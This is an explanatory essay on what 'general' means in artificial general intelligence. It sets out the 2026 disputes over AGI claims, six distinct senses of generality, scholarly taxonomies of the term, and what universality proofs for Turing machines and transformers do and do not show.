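# The word "general" in artificial intelligence: its senses, what universality proofs show, and how to say what a general system must do

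## Where did AI get the word "general", and why is it disputed now?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle many kinds of intellectual work, rather than just one job. Researchers first used the term for a goal, and companies now also use it for a milestone that can be dated. No definition is widely accepted, and the rival definitions differ enough that informed people looking at much the same machines have placed the arrival of AGI in 2023, in 2026 and at some unspecified time in the future.

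The dispute sharpened in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. The following weekend Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". In the same post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), he wrote that more than 100,000 Nvidia processors were behind Astra and that 400,000 were coming next. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) pointed out that this was his second such declaration of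 the year.

A week after the launch the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, examined both statements. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Brockman as adding "For me personally, I do think we're there", and observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. (The society links that line to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), where it does not occur, though Fried's account of the briefing has the same belief in paraphrase.)

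In the Stratechery interview itself, Brockman was more guarded. He called AGI "this blurry thing", for which people have their own definitions, and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, which never came. He thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". Taken literally, this is a forecast about when enough people will be satisfied, each by their own standard, so no test of Astra could confirm it.

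OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). But OpenAI did not formally claim in the launch materials to have met that definition, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026). When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on it) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (New Stack, cited in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Days before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

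Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, and Huang's post does read like marketing. But marketing doesn't explain why researchers with no product to launch wanted the word "general" for decades.

### A program for any problem

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. An archived copy of their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated 30 December 1958, and they published it in the proceedings of a computing congress the next year (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959). Norvig's textbook chapter *GPS* describes the vision as one program that could solve any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem".

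GPS treated a problem as an expression to turn into another expression, using a list of permitted rules. It compared the current expression with the target, picked out a difference, and looked for a rule that reduces differences of that kind. If the rule did not apply yet, making it apply became a subgoal. This method is called means-ends analysis. Suppose the starting expression is "R and (not-P implies Q)" and the target is "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so GPS first swaps them to get "(not-P implies Q) and R". The left half now has "implies" where the target has "or". A rule of logic rewrites "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q", and swapping P and Q gives the target.

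In principle, GPS can solve any problem that someone can write in the right logical form, with a path from hypotheses to conclusion. Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver* gives proofs in logic and Euclidean geometry as the prime examples. However, if ten rules apply at each step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences for a twenty-step proof. Choosing rules by the differences they reduce cuts that number, sometimes enormously, but doesn't guarantee that the program finds the proof in a reasonable time.

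So "general" in the program's name described its method. GPS handled goals and subgoals the same way in every subject, while a person supplied the rules for each one and did a good part of the work by writing that "suitable description". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, credited GPS with being the first system to separate the method from the rules, but he judged it a failure as a general problem solver. He argued in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that most problems do not come as expressions to transform, and that most of the knowledge people use to reach their goals does not reduce to transformation rules.

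McCarthy chose generality as the subject of his 1971 Turing Award lecture but never published the lecture because he could not get his thoughts into satisfactory form. In 1986 he wrote a replacement, which *Communications of the ACM* published under the same title in 1987. In it, he called the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever".

He described two symptoms of the problem. A small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the program from the data structures up. And nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could draw on, covering such things as what happens when a robot moves an object, what people can be expected to know about their families, and how buying and selling work. His example was MYCIN, a medical program that had many rules for inferring which bacterium was making a patient ill but could not express the fact that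 bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. A program of the same rule-based type could contain the definition of a sterile container (sealed, with every bacterium in it dead), but it could not work out that heating a sealed can kills all the bacteria inside, because it could only handle bacteria one at a time, by name.

McCarthy's own remedy was to write common sense down as sentences of logic, and he openly acknowledged the difficulties. For example, the axiom that birds can fly has exceptions for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete, and a critic can keep adding more. Later work on logics that tolerate exceptions helped, but the general database remained "elusive".

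The paper also contains an early warning about the word "general". R. M. Friedberg had represented behaviour as a computer program, which McCarthy called a completely general representation. The machine learned by making random changes to the program and testing the result, but it only learned to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. A small change in behaviour rarely corresponds to a small change in program text, so the system could learn very little even though it could represent any behaviour.

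McCarthy, then, could point to ways in which programs lacked generality, but he did not say how much of it would be enough.

### A name for what chess machines lacked

Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of "artificial general intelligence" to 1989, while Dictionary.com dates it to between 2005 and 2010. They probably differ because one counts an isolated early use and the other counts from when people started repeating the phrase. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in a 1997 article about future technology and its risks, but it did not catch on then.

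The term "AGI" caught on through a book. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel (2011) admits in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he didn't love it. The main competitor was "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, but the philosopher John Searle had already given it a different meaning, to do with whether machines have minds. Its opposite, "weak AI", was also needlessly insulting to the makers of systems such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played chess very well.

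The term "AGI" was a reaction against systems like Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that some researchers felt their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. They used "AGI" to return to that original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in the field then, heard the term as a put-down that separated researchers doing the real thing from everyone else. The two accounts differ on the motive, but in both the term distinguishes AGI from systems built for one task.

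We can call a chatbot more general than Deep Blue without saying how general a system must be to count as general. Goertzel used the word in this comparative way when he wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others. But a claim that AGI *has arrived* requires a threshold, and the comparative use never gave us one.

The term also implied a level of ability from the start. Goertzel describes the book's subject as AI "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond", so the comparison with humans was there in 2002, alongside the contrast with narrow systems. Later, people began to treat the level as the whole meaning. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, traces this change and objects that how capable a system is and how general it is are separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow,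 while the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were general even though they could barely express themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, goes further and holds that AGI arrived with those language models, a case he had made in 2023 with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. That view is reasonable if "general" marks a contrast with single-task systems, and it seems eccentric only if AGI is taken to mean a high level of performance.

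### What goes into a claim of generality

We can better see where such disagreements come from by comparing a chess program like Deep Blue with a present-day chatbot and asking what we would have to settle before calling either one general.

A *task* is something to do, together with a way of telling whether it has been done, such as winning from this position or translating this letter. The *task domain* is the set of tasks that a claim covers. The chess program's domain is every legal chess position. The chatbot's is usually left vague, something like "whatever a user might ask". Domains also change over time. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell says that when robots kept struggling with physical objects, the common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks, which narrowed the domain to what a person can do at a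 computer with an internet connection.

The *task distribution* sets how much each task counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chess program succeeds at every chess task and nothing else, while the chatbot succeeds at 20% of the chess tasks and 80% of the others. If chess tasks have a share *w* of the total weight, the chess program scores *w* and the chatbot scores 0.2*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), or 0.8 − 0.6*w*. The scores are equal at *w* = 0.5, and the chess program scores higher when *w* is larger. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the ranking even if neither system changes.

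The *environment* is whatever the system acts on and receives information from. The chess program has a board, an opponent and a clock. A chatbot that operates a computer deals with websites, files and other people, all of which change. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, calls an environment open when the system may meet circumstances outside its past experience, so that patterns it has relied on can stop holding. Chess, whose rules never change, is closed in this sense.

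Nobody can test a system on every task in a large domain, so testers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Five hundred chess problems can represent chess fairly well, but it is much harder to choose five hundred questions that represent everything people ask a chatbot. The *success threshold* is the score or standard at which a task counts as done. Changing it can shift the date when AI is said to have succeeded at a task by decades. Chess programs could beat some amateurs in the 1960s, about thirty years before one beat the world champion in a match.

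The *resource budget* covers the time, computation, memory, data, tools and human help that the system may use. A chess program plays worse with one second per move than with an hour. If the chatbot may use a chess program as a tool, it plays superb chess, but people will disagree about whether the chatbot is the one playing. Astra, a frontier system, scored 62.7% on one test of unfamiliar games under the standard set-up. Business Standard notes that it scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

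*Training* is the process that adjusts a system, using data or experience, before people use it. Deep Blue's makers wrote most of its chess knowledge in by hand, whereas a chatbot acquires its abilities by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, followed by further training. *Generalisation* is performance on cases that were not in the training data, and a system can do it without being general. A chess program that learns from past games generalises in almost every new game, because it soon reaches positions that appeared in none of the past ones, but it can still only play chess. If the rules changed so that the knight moved differently, programmers would have to change the chess program, which is the first of McCarthy's symptoms. A chatbot's user could explain the new move in a sentence, though the chatbot might then play badly.

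This vocabulary may not settle the dispute. It would if every claim of generality specified the same four things: the tasks a system does, how they are weighted, the standard it meets and the budget it works within. Minsky, Huang and OpenAI's charter would then differ only in what they specified, as people differ over how tall a tall person has to be.

Xu's survey of usage finds that some researchers call a system general when it can solve a wide range of problems, and others when it can solve problems that its developers did not specify in advance. Xu thinks general intelligence needs both abilities, but that the two together are still not enough. Programmers could in theory give a machine a thousand skills by writing a thousand separate solutions. The machine would meet the first criterion but have no way to solve a problem outside that list, and lengthening the list or raising the standard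 would not give it one. The General Problem Solver (GPS) was general in another sense, because its method contained no knowledge of any particular subject. "General" may therefore be one concept whose details vary from speaker to speaker, or several concepts that share a word. If it is several, evidence that a system is general in one sense may not be evidence that it is general in the others.

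## How many different things does the word mean?

The count ranges from one to more than seventy, depending on how finely one distinguishes the meanings. About two decades ago, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed definitions of intelligence, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) puts the total at more than seventy. Legg and Hutter also condensed them into a single idea, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) quote this definition in *On the Measure of a Model*.

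A more useful count needs a rule for when two uses of the word differ in meaning. One workable rule is that they differ if a system could be general in one use and not in the other, even after everyone has agreed on the tasks, the standard and the budget. If no such system is possible, the speakers share one sense and have only filled in its details differently. By that rule, most uses of "general" to describe systems have one of six senses.

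### Six senses

*Universality* is the ability in principle, with no limit on time, memory or data, to compute or learn anything in a formally defined class. The class is usually everything that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used "general" in this sense in December 2025, when he replied to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Hassabis wrote that the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)", and said he meant this "in the Turing Machine sense" (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) reproduces the exchange). He was describing a system's design, which can have this property before the system has learned anything.

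*Breadth* is the range of tasks a system performs now to a stated standard. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, define generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". To reach their "Competent AGI" level, a system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that a system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Dhar and colleagues use an average instead of a threshold, defining a model's generality as its expected performance over a weighted set of tasks. Their definition also describes what the system does now.

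*Adaptability* is the range of new tasks a system can learn with a stated amount of time, data and help. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whom Morris and colleagues quote, suggested in 2015 that AGI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025) requires a system that "adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". Among current tests, ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, comes closest to this sense. It gives no instructions, so a system has to work out both the rules and the aim by trying things. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra, when it could keep its reasoning between moves, used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. Counting moves makes sense if adaptability is the target, because moves are part of what a system uses up in learning.

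*Evenness* means solving all tasks up to some difficulty, rather than a mix of easy and hard ones. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, call an agent fully general only if it "covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty". They measure this separately from capability, which is roughly how far up the scale of difficulty the agent gets. On 25 problems in continuing a series of letters, one human scored higher than a machine on generality but lower on capability. The machine solved more problems, but its results were less consistent as the problems got harder. On another set of tests, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

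The *common factor*, or *g*, comes from psychology. Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one test of mental ability usually did well on the others, and he inferred a single underlying quantity that would account for much of the pattern. Biologists now look for the same thing in animals. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* explains that they look for one factor that rises with performance on every task and accounts for more than 30% of the variation. "General" here describes how scores vary across a group. Scott-Phillips, Barton and colleagues (2017) therefore call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". This sense matters in AI partly because the term "AGI" echoes *g*, which *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) lists among the term's original attractions.

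*General-purpose* means built or offered for many uses rather than one. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI, reprinted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires systems to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), writing about regulation in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast "narrow task-specific assistants" with "highly autonomous general-purpose systems". The computer scientist Richard Sutton uses the phrase for methods that keep improving as computing power grows. A general-purpose method can produce a product with one purpose, so it helps to ask whether a speaker means the method or the product.

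### Why "as general as a human" is not a seventh sense

Many people use "general" to mean roughly "as wide-ranging as a person". Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets out a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

This use specifies a task domain (what people do) and a standard of comparison (people), but not how the system should relate to that domain. Legg and Goertzel's definition describes a machine that can already do the human range of tasks, while Shanahan's describes one that can learn them. A fast learner that has so far learned very little could therefore meet Shanahan's definition but not Legg and Goertzel's.

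*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that even the comparator is undefined, because people differ in their upbringing, schooling and access to tools, nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or on how to combine the scores, and no fixed budget applies. It calls "human-level" "a sociological comparison" that cannot serve as a definition. The objection is fair when the phrase is used without qualification. Morris and colleagues partly answer it by naming a percentile and saying which adults they count, but they still have to choose the tasks.

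### Generality and generalisation

The word *generalisation* causes a different confusion, because it sounds like the name for what general systems do, but narrow systems can generalise too. A chess program can generalise to new positions and still play only chess. Conversely, a table of stored answers to ten thousand exam questions covers dozens of subjects but fails on any question that isn't in the table.

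In a footnote, Dhar and colleagues define generality as observed performance across environments and distinguish it from "generalization" in learning theory, which is how well success on training data carries over to new data. Other writers combine the two. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* describes an AGI system as one that "has a general scope and is good at generalization across various goals and contexts". The first half of this definition requires breadth, but a system with a much smaller scope could satisfy the second.

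"Generalisation" can mean handling new cases of a familiar task, as the chess program does, or handling kinds of task the system never trained on. Developers of language models have aimed for the second by training a model on many differently worded tasks at once, so that it can cope with instructions it has not seen before. This second sense is close to adaptability, but a claim of adaptability has to state what it took to learn the new task, whereas people often report that a model "generalises" without saying this.

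### Can a system have one and lack another?

A new computer with no software is universal in principle, because with enough memory and the right program it could compute anything that any computer can. But it has no breadth, since it cannot translate a sentence or play a move of chess. It would score zero on every task, so lowering the standard or choosing easier tasks would not help.

Xu's imagined machine with a thousand separately written skills has breadth but not adaptability. If its users can only choose among those skills, it isn't universal either, although the computer it runs on may be.

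Many people will refuse to call this machine general. Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes a related complaint about present-day AI, that making models larger produces "broader narrow intelligence", which covers more tasks while people still do much of the adapting. The phrase makes sense because Kriuk wants systems that adapt on their own. It would be close to a contradiction if "general" meant breadth. A longer list of tasks doesn't answer the complaint, because it shows breadth and Kriuk is asking for adaptation. Morris and colleagues require both, and treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. Their definition would exclude the thousand-skill machine, but breadth and adaptation are still separate properties when a definition requires both.

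The opposite case is a bright school-leaver who cannot cook, keep accounts or drive, but learns each within weeks. The thousand-skill machine easily beats the school-leaver on the day of the test, but may lose if they are tested again a few years later.

Universality is different from adaptability, though Hassabis's phrasing suggests that the two might be merged. If a universal system can *learn* anything computable given enough time, then universality might just be adaptability with unlimited time. But a bare computer can be universal without learning anything, because a person writes its programs. And if two systems could each learn anything eventually, one in an afternoon and the other in a million years, they would be equally universal, but nobody would call them equally adaptable.

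A system can be even without being strong. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask whether we can conceive of a general system that is not very intelligent, such as an assistant that can only do a wide range of simple things. We can conceive of one that sets timers, spells common words, adds small numbers and looks up addresses, never fails at anything that easy, and never succeeds at anything harder. This assistant is perfectly even, but it has no breadth when measured against skilled adults.

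Today's chatbots are closer to the reverse. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks they already have general intelligence, told the Poggio Lab at MIT that the models are "certainly jagged" but better than he and his interviewer at many things. He judges them by how much they can do and accepts the gaps. A critic who points to a simple question that a model got wrong is usually objecting to unevenness, so both can be right about the same model.

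Dhar and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They first define generality as average performance, then point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest ones. They therefore propose a second measure, adapted from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, of how tightly a model's successes cluster at the easy end of the difficulty range, and they also call this "a direct measure of generality". Their argument for the second definition is also a good reason to think that the first describes a different property.

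A group of systems can have a large common factor without any of them being broad, and can be broad without having a common factor. Suppose someone tests fifty chess programs of different strengths on openings, endgames and tactical puzzles. The stronger programs will probably do better on all three, which gives a large common factor, even though none of the programs can do anything except play chess. If the test subjects are instead fifty identical copies of an excellent chatbot that always gives the same answer to the same question, every copy gets the same scores. There is then no variation for a common factor to explain, however broad the chatbot is.

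General-purpose is the easiest sense to separate from the others, since it depends on what people intend or permit. A company can offer an assistant for every job in the office even if the assistant does most of them badly. Another can take a broad model and sell it only for booking flights. OpenAI limits Astra's most dangerous cybersecurity abilities to a small group of vetted users, so the model can do things that most customers aren't allowed to use it for.

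| System | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A programmable computer with no software | Universality | Breadth, adaptability |
| A menu of a thousand fixed single-task programs | Breadth | Adaptability, universality |
| A novice who learns fast | Adaptability | Breadth |
| An assistant that does every simple task and nothing harder | Evenness | Breadth at a demanding standard |
| A chatbot with many strong skills and some odd failures | Breadth | Evenness |
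| Fifty chess programs of different strengths | A common factor | Breadth |
| Fifty identical copies of a broad chatbot | Breadth | A common factor |
| An office assistant that does most jobs badly | A general purpose | Breadth |
| A broad model sold only for booking flights | Breadth | A general purpose |

### How scholars have sorted the uses

Someone could accept every row of that table and still object that the cases are contrived, that in real minds these properties occur together, and that "general" is a good name for the combination. Studies of animals are relevant to this objection.

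Mitchell (2024) observes in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that many AI practitioners see intelligence very differently from the people who study human and animal cognition. But the students of cognition have trouble with the word as well. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, tried to explain how general intelligence evolves in humans and other species. They favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that access to knowledge kept alive by a social group creates pressure for abilities that work in any domain. In a short commentary called *Domains of generality* (2017), the philosophers Buskell and Halina counted the ways in which the article describes such abilities, and found five:

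- the capacity to develop or behave differently in different surroundings, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity
- a mind that is not divided into specialised modules
- skills that an individual has to build up through learning or development
- reasoning
- belief, or something like it

These readings are not equivalent, and the choice between them affects whether the hypothesis is true. Even bryozoans, small sea creatures also known as sea-moss, have plasticity, and a varied environment is enough to favour it without any culture. Reasoning from something like belief is a better candidate for a cultural explanation, because it needs mental states that track the world without triggering one fixed response. But octopuses seem to have such states, and they are not social and often meet only to mate. They may be a counterexample to the hypothesis even on the reading that most favours it.

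Buskell and Halina also consider the package reply and think it needs more support. They note that in grackles and New Caledonian crows, flexible behaviour occurs independently of innovativeness, problem-solving ability, problem-solving speed and brain size. So some of the supposed parts of general intelligence are separable in some animals. They may not be separable in every kind of mind, and in humans the long record of correlated test scores suggests at least some clustering. Researchers therefore have to measure how far the parts go together in each kind of mind, and can't infer the answer for AI systems from humans.

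*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) maps definitions of AGI on two axes. The first is whether the system must be able to *learn* tasks or to *do* them straight away. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter, which refers to "economically valuable work", is about doing important human tasks. The paper's own proposal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is about learning important tasks, whether or not humans can do them. The paper plots the well-known definitions on these axes and groups them into three clusters: "Adaptive Generalists", which stress learning in open-ended settings; "Cognitive Mirrors", which aim to reproduce human abilities; and "Economic Engines", which stress useful work.

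The learn–do axis distinguishes adaptability from breadth. The other axis is the choice of task domain. The human range is one of its four settings, which fits the view that this range isn't a separate property. The map doesn't include evenness or the common factor. The authors also deliberately leave out a possible third axis, from observable ability to subjective understanding, because they see no way to test it.

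They are less careful about the word when they come to judge the definitions they have plotted. They fault OpenAI's charter as "clearly not General" because it covers only some tasks, and they mark several human-centred definitions as inconsistent on similar grounds. That verdict follows only if "general" has to mean something near universality, and most of the people they criticise were using it for breadth. (The table of verdicts lists the charter's wording twice, once crediting it to Morris and colleagues by mistake, and gives a different reason for failure each time.)

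*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts definitions of AGI by how they answer nine questions, and treats the answers as political and ethical choices as well as technical ones. Does economic value decide which tasks matter? Must the system act in the physical world? Must it think as people do, or only get the same results? How important is generality? Does intelligence belong only to individuals, or can a firm or all of humanity have it? Is intelligence only a means to given ends, or does it include judging which ends are worth having? Must the definition be measurable? Which tasks and benchmarks count? Does the definition borrow *g* from psychology?

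Deciding how much weight to give each task in a benchmark involves value judgments. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. This implies that arithmetic and factual accuracy are among the less important parts, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that the pair never explain why.

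Blili-Hamelin and colleagues keep generality and *g* under separate headings and explain why in a footnote. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield locates generality in the flexibility people show when they look after children, bargain at a market or find their way around the neighbourhood. This flexibility is a set of varied abilities in one person, whereas *g* is a variable that tracks scores across many people. The distinction is hard to maintain. Under the heading of *g*, they criticise a 2021 paper by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues for trying to find the factor in machines. If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mean the paper that separates generality from capability, they overlook its main proposal, a measure for single agents that doesn't depend on any population.

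The three works come from different fields and have different aims, but each concludes that people use the word for properties that are not equivalent. None treats the rival accounts as better or worse measures of a single quantity. All three also distinguish the ability to learn or adjust from something else that is taken for generality, whether present performance, a statistical factor or the structure of a mind. They agree that the choice of sense has consequences, affecting which explanation of animal intelligence survives in one case and which machines people try to build in the other two. None of the three lists includes evenness across tasks, though people may have it in mind when they are surprised that a system that can write a legal brief has miscounted the letters in a word.

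## What does a proof that a system is universal show?

A proof of universality shows that a system's design doesn't rule out any task of a certain formal kind. It usually assumes something that real systems lack, such as unlimited memory, unlimited time or a program that someone has already written. Arguments about general AI draw on such theorems about computation, function approximation and learning to act.

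### A machine that runs any program

Turing's machine, which he described in a 1937 paper, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine uses its current state and the symbol under the head to look up which symbol to write, which direction to move and which state to enter next. A machine whose table is for addition can only add.

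Turing showed that a machine with one fixed table of instructions can simulate any other Turing machine. The tape of this universal machine starts with a description of the other machine, followed by that machine's input. The universal machine follows the description and produces the same output. If the other machine never stops, the universal machine doesn't stop either. Ordinary computers work the same way, running different software on the same hardware.

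The proof assumes that the tape already holds a description of the machine to be simulated. The universal machine will run a chess program if it is given one, but the theorem does not produce one.

A universal system can also be very simple. In 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has only 30 entries. Rule 110 is simpler still. It acts on a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and updates them all at once. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right holds 1. A 1 stays as it is unless both its neighbours hold 1, in which case it becomes 0. In a proof published in 2004, Matthew Cook showed that patterns moving along such a row can carry out any computation. But like a computer with no software, Rule 110 has no breadth until someone encodes both a program and its data in the starting row, against a background pattern that repeats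 forever on either side.

### Language models as universal computers

Today's chatbots run on transformers, neural networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output the next one. The new token joins the sequence and the network runs again. The network can take in only a limited number of tokens at a time (its context window) and calculates with a limited number of digits (its precision). The tokens a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, can serve as working memory.

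In work published in full in 2021, Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved that transformers can simulate any Turing machine. Brosamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, call it the fundamental work on the subject and note that many later proofs reuse its techniques. But the proof relies on exact arithmetic with unlimited digits and on a context window that grows with every token. These are strong assumptions, since a single number with unlimited digits could store an entire tape.

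Later proofs removed some of these assumptions. Many earlier proofs used "hard" attention, in which the network draws only on the positions with the highest scores, whereas real transformers use a smoother weighting called softmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves universality for softmax transformers with a chain of thought, as long as the network also encodes how far apart tokens are. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps hard attention but fixes both the precision and the number of parameters, so only the window has to grow.

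Li and Wang's construction treats the window as a queue. The oldest token holds the next symbol of the simulated tape, and the newest holds the simulated machine's current state. The transformer reads both, applies the matching rule and writes a new token. The oldest token then drops out, so the whole tape passes through the window repeatedly. A computation that needs *s* cells of memory needs a window proportional to *s*, and if it takes *t* steps, the number of tokens grows in proportion to *t* × *s*. A million steps on a thousand cells would take on the order of a billion tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) reduces both the window and the number of tokens by running the network's layers several times for each token, but the window still has to grow with the memory the computation needs.

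Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that a transformer whose window grows is not a single transformer, and that most of the published proofs therefore cover a family of models, with larger members for longer inputs. They compare this to electronic circuits. For any computable yes-or-no problem and any input length, someone could design a circuit that solves the problem for inputs of that length, but nobody concludes from this that a single circuit is universal.

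A chatbot has a fixed context window, so what it can compute depends on what the surrounding software does when the text no longer fits. Cui and colleagues worked this out for several arrangements. If the software replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the system has a constant amount of memory however long the input is, so it cannot reliably check whether two long strings are the same or whether a long binary addition is correct. If the software slides the window along the text and adds each new token at the far end, the system's memory grows in proportion to the length of the input. If the model may add two tokens at a step instead of one, the text can grow and the system can become universal. If the software can run Python programs, the system is universal whatever the transformer does, because Python is universal.

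Dale Schuurmans had already argued in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that a fixed model becomes universal when it can read from and write to an external memory. Critics could reply that the software handling the memory did part of the computing. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini therefore removed most of that software in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) and tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

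"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" translates Neary and Woods's 15-state universal machine into 2,027 rules of the form "if the next two symbols are these, add this to the end". The researchers put all the rules in Gemini's prompt, repeatedly showed it the next two symbols of a string, and added its reply to the end of that string. With the model's randomness switched off, they tested each of the 2,027 cases once, and Gemini gave the right reply every time. Because the rules together simulate a universal machine, Gemini also simulates one when used with this prompt and procedure.

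The result is sound, but what Gemini contributes is the ability to look up an entry in a long list. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine under the same procedure. A 4-gram model is a much older and weaker kind of language model, essentially a table of which symbols follow which, and it can't hold a conversation. The simulation is also extremely slow. By their formula, moving the simulated head one cell to the right on a string of 100 symbols takes 980,400 calls to the model. (Moving it to the left takes 200.)

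*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves negative results about transformers that stay fixed while their input grows without limit. With fixed precision, no such transformer can do exact arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought, because rounding makes the codes for different positions repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero. Unlimited precision doesn't remove the difficulty. In a transformer with *L* layers, changing one earlier symbol in an input of length *n* changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln *n*)<sup>*L*−1</sup>/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. But changing one digit in a sum changes the answer, however long the sum is. The paper uses this bound to prove that a transformer produced by a randomised training process has zero probability of getting every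 length right, provided there are few enough ways in which it may write out its working.

This is compatible with Li and Wang's result, because they adjust the window and the position codes as inputs get longer. It is also less damaging than it sounds. Some sums are too long for a laptop's finite memory as well, and we call a laptop universal only because we imagine adding memory whenever it runs out. To prove that an agent built from transformers is universal, Qiao and colleagues similarly give it a memory module that can grow without limit.

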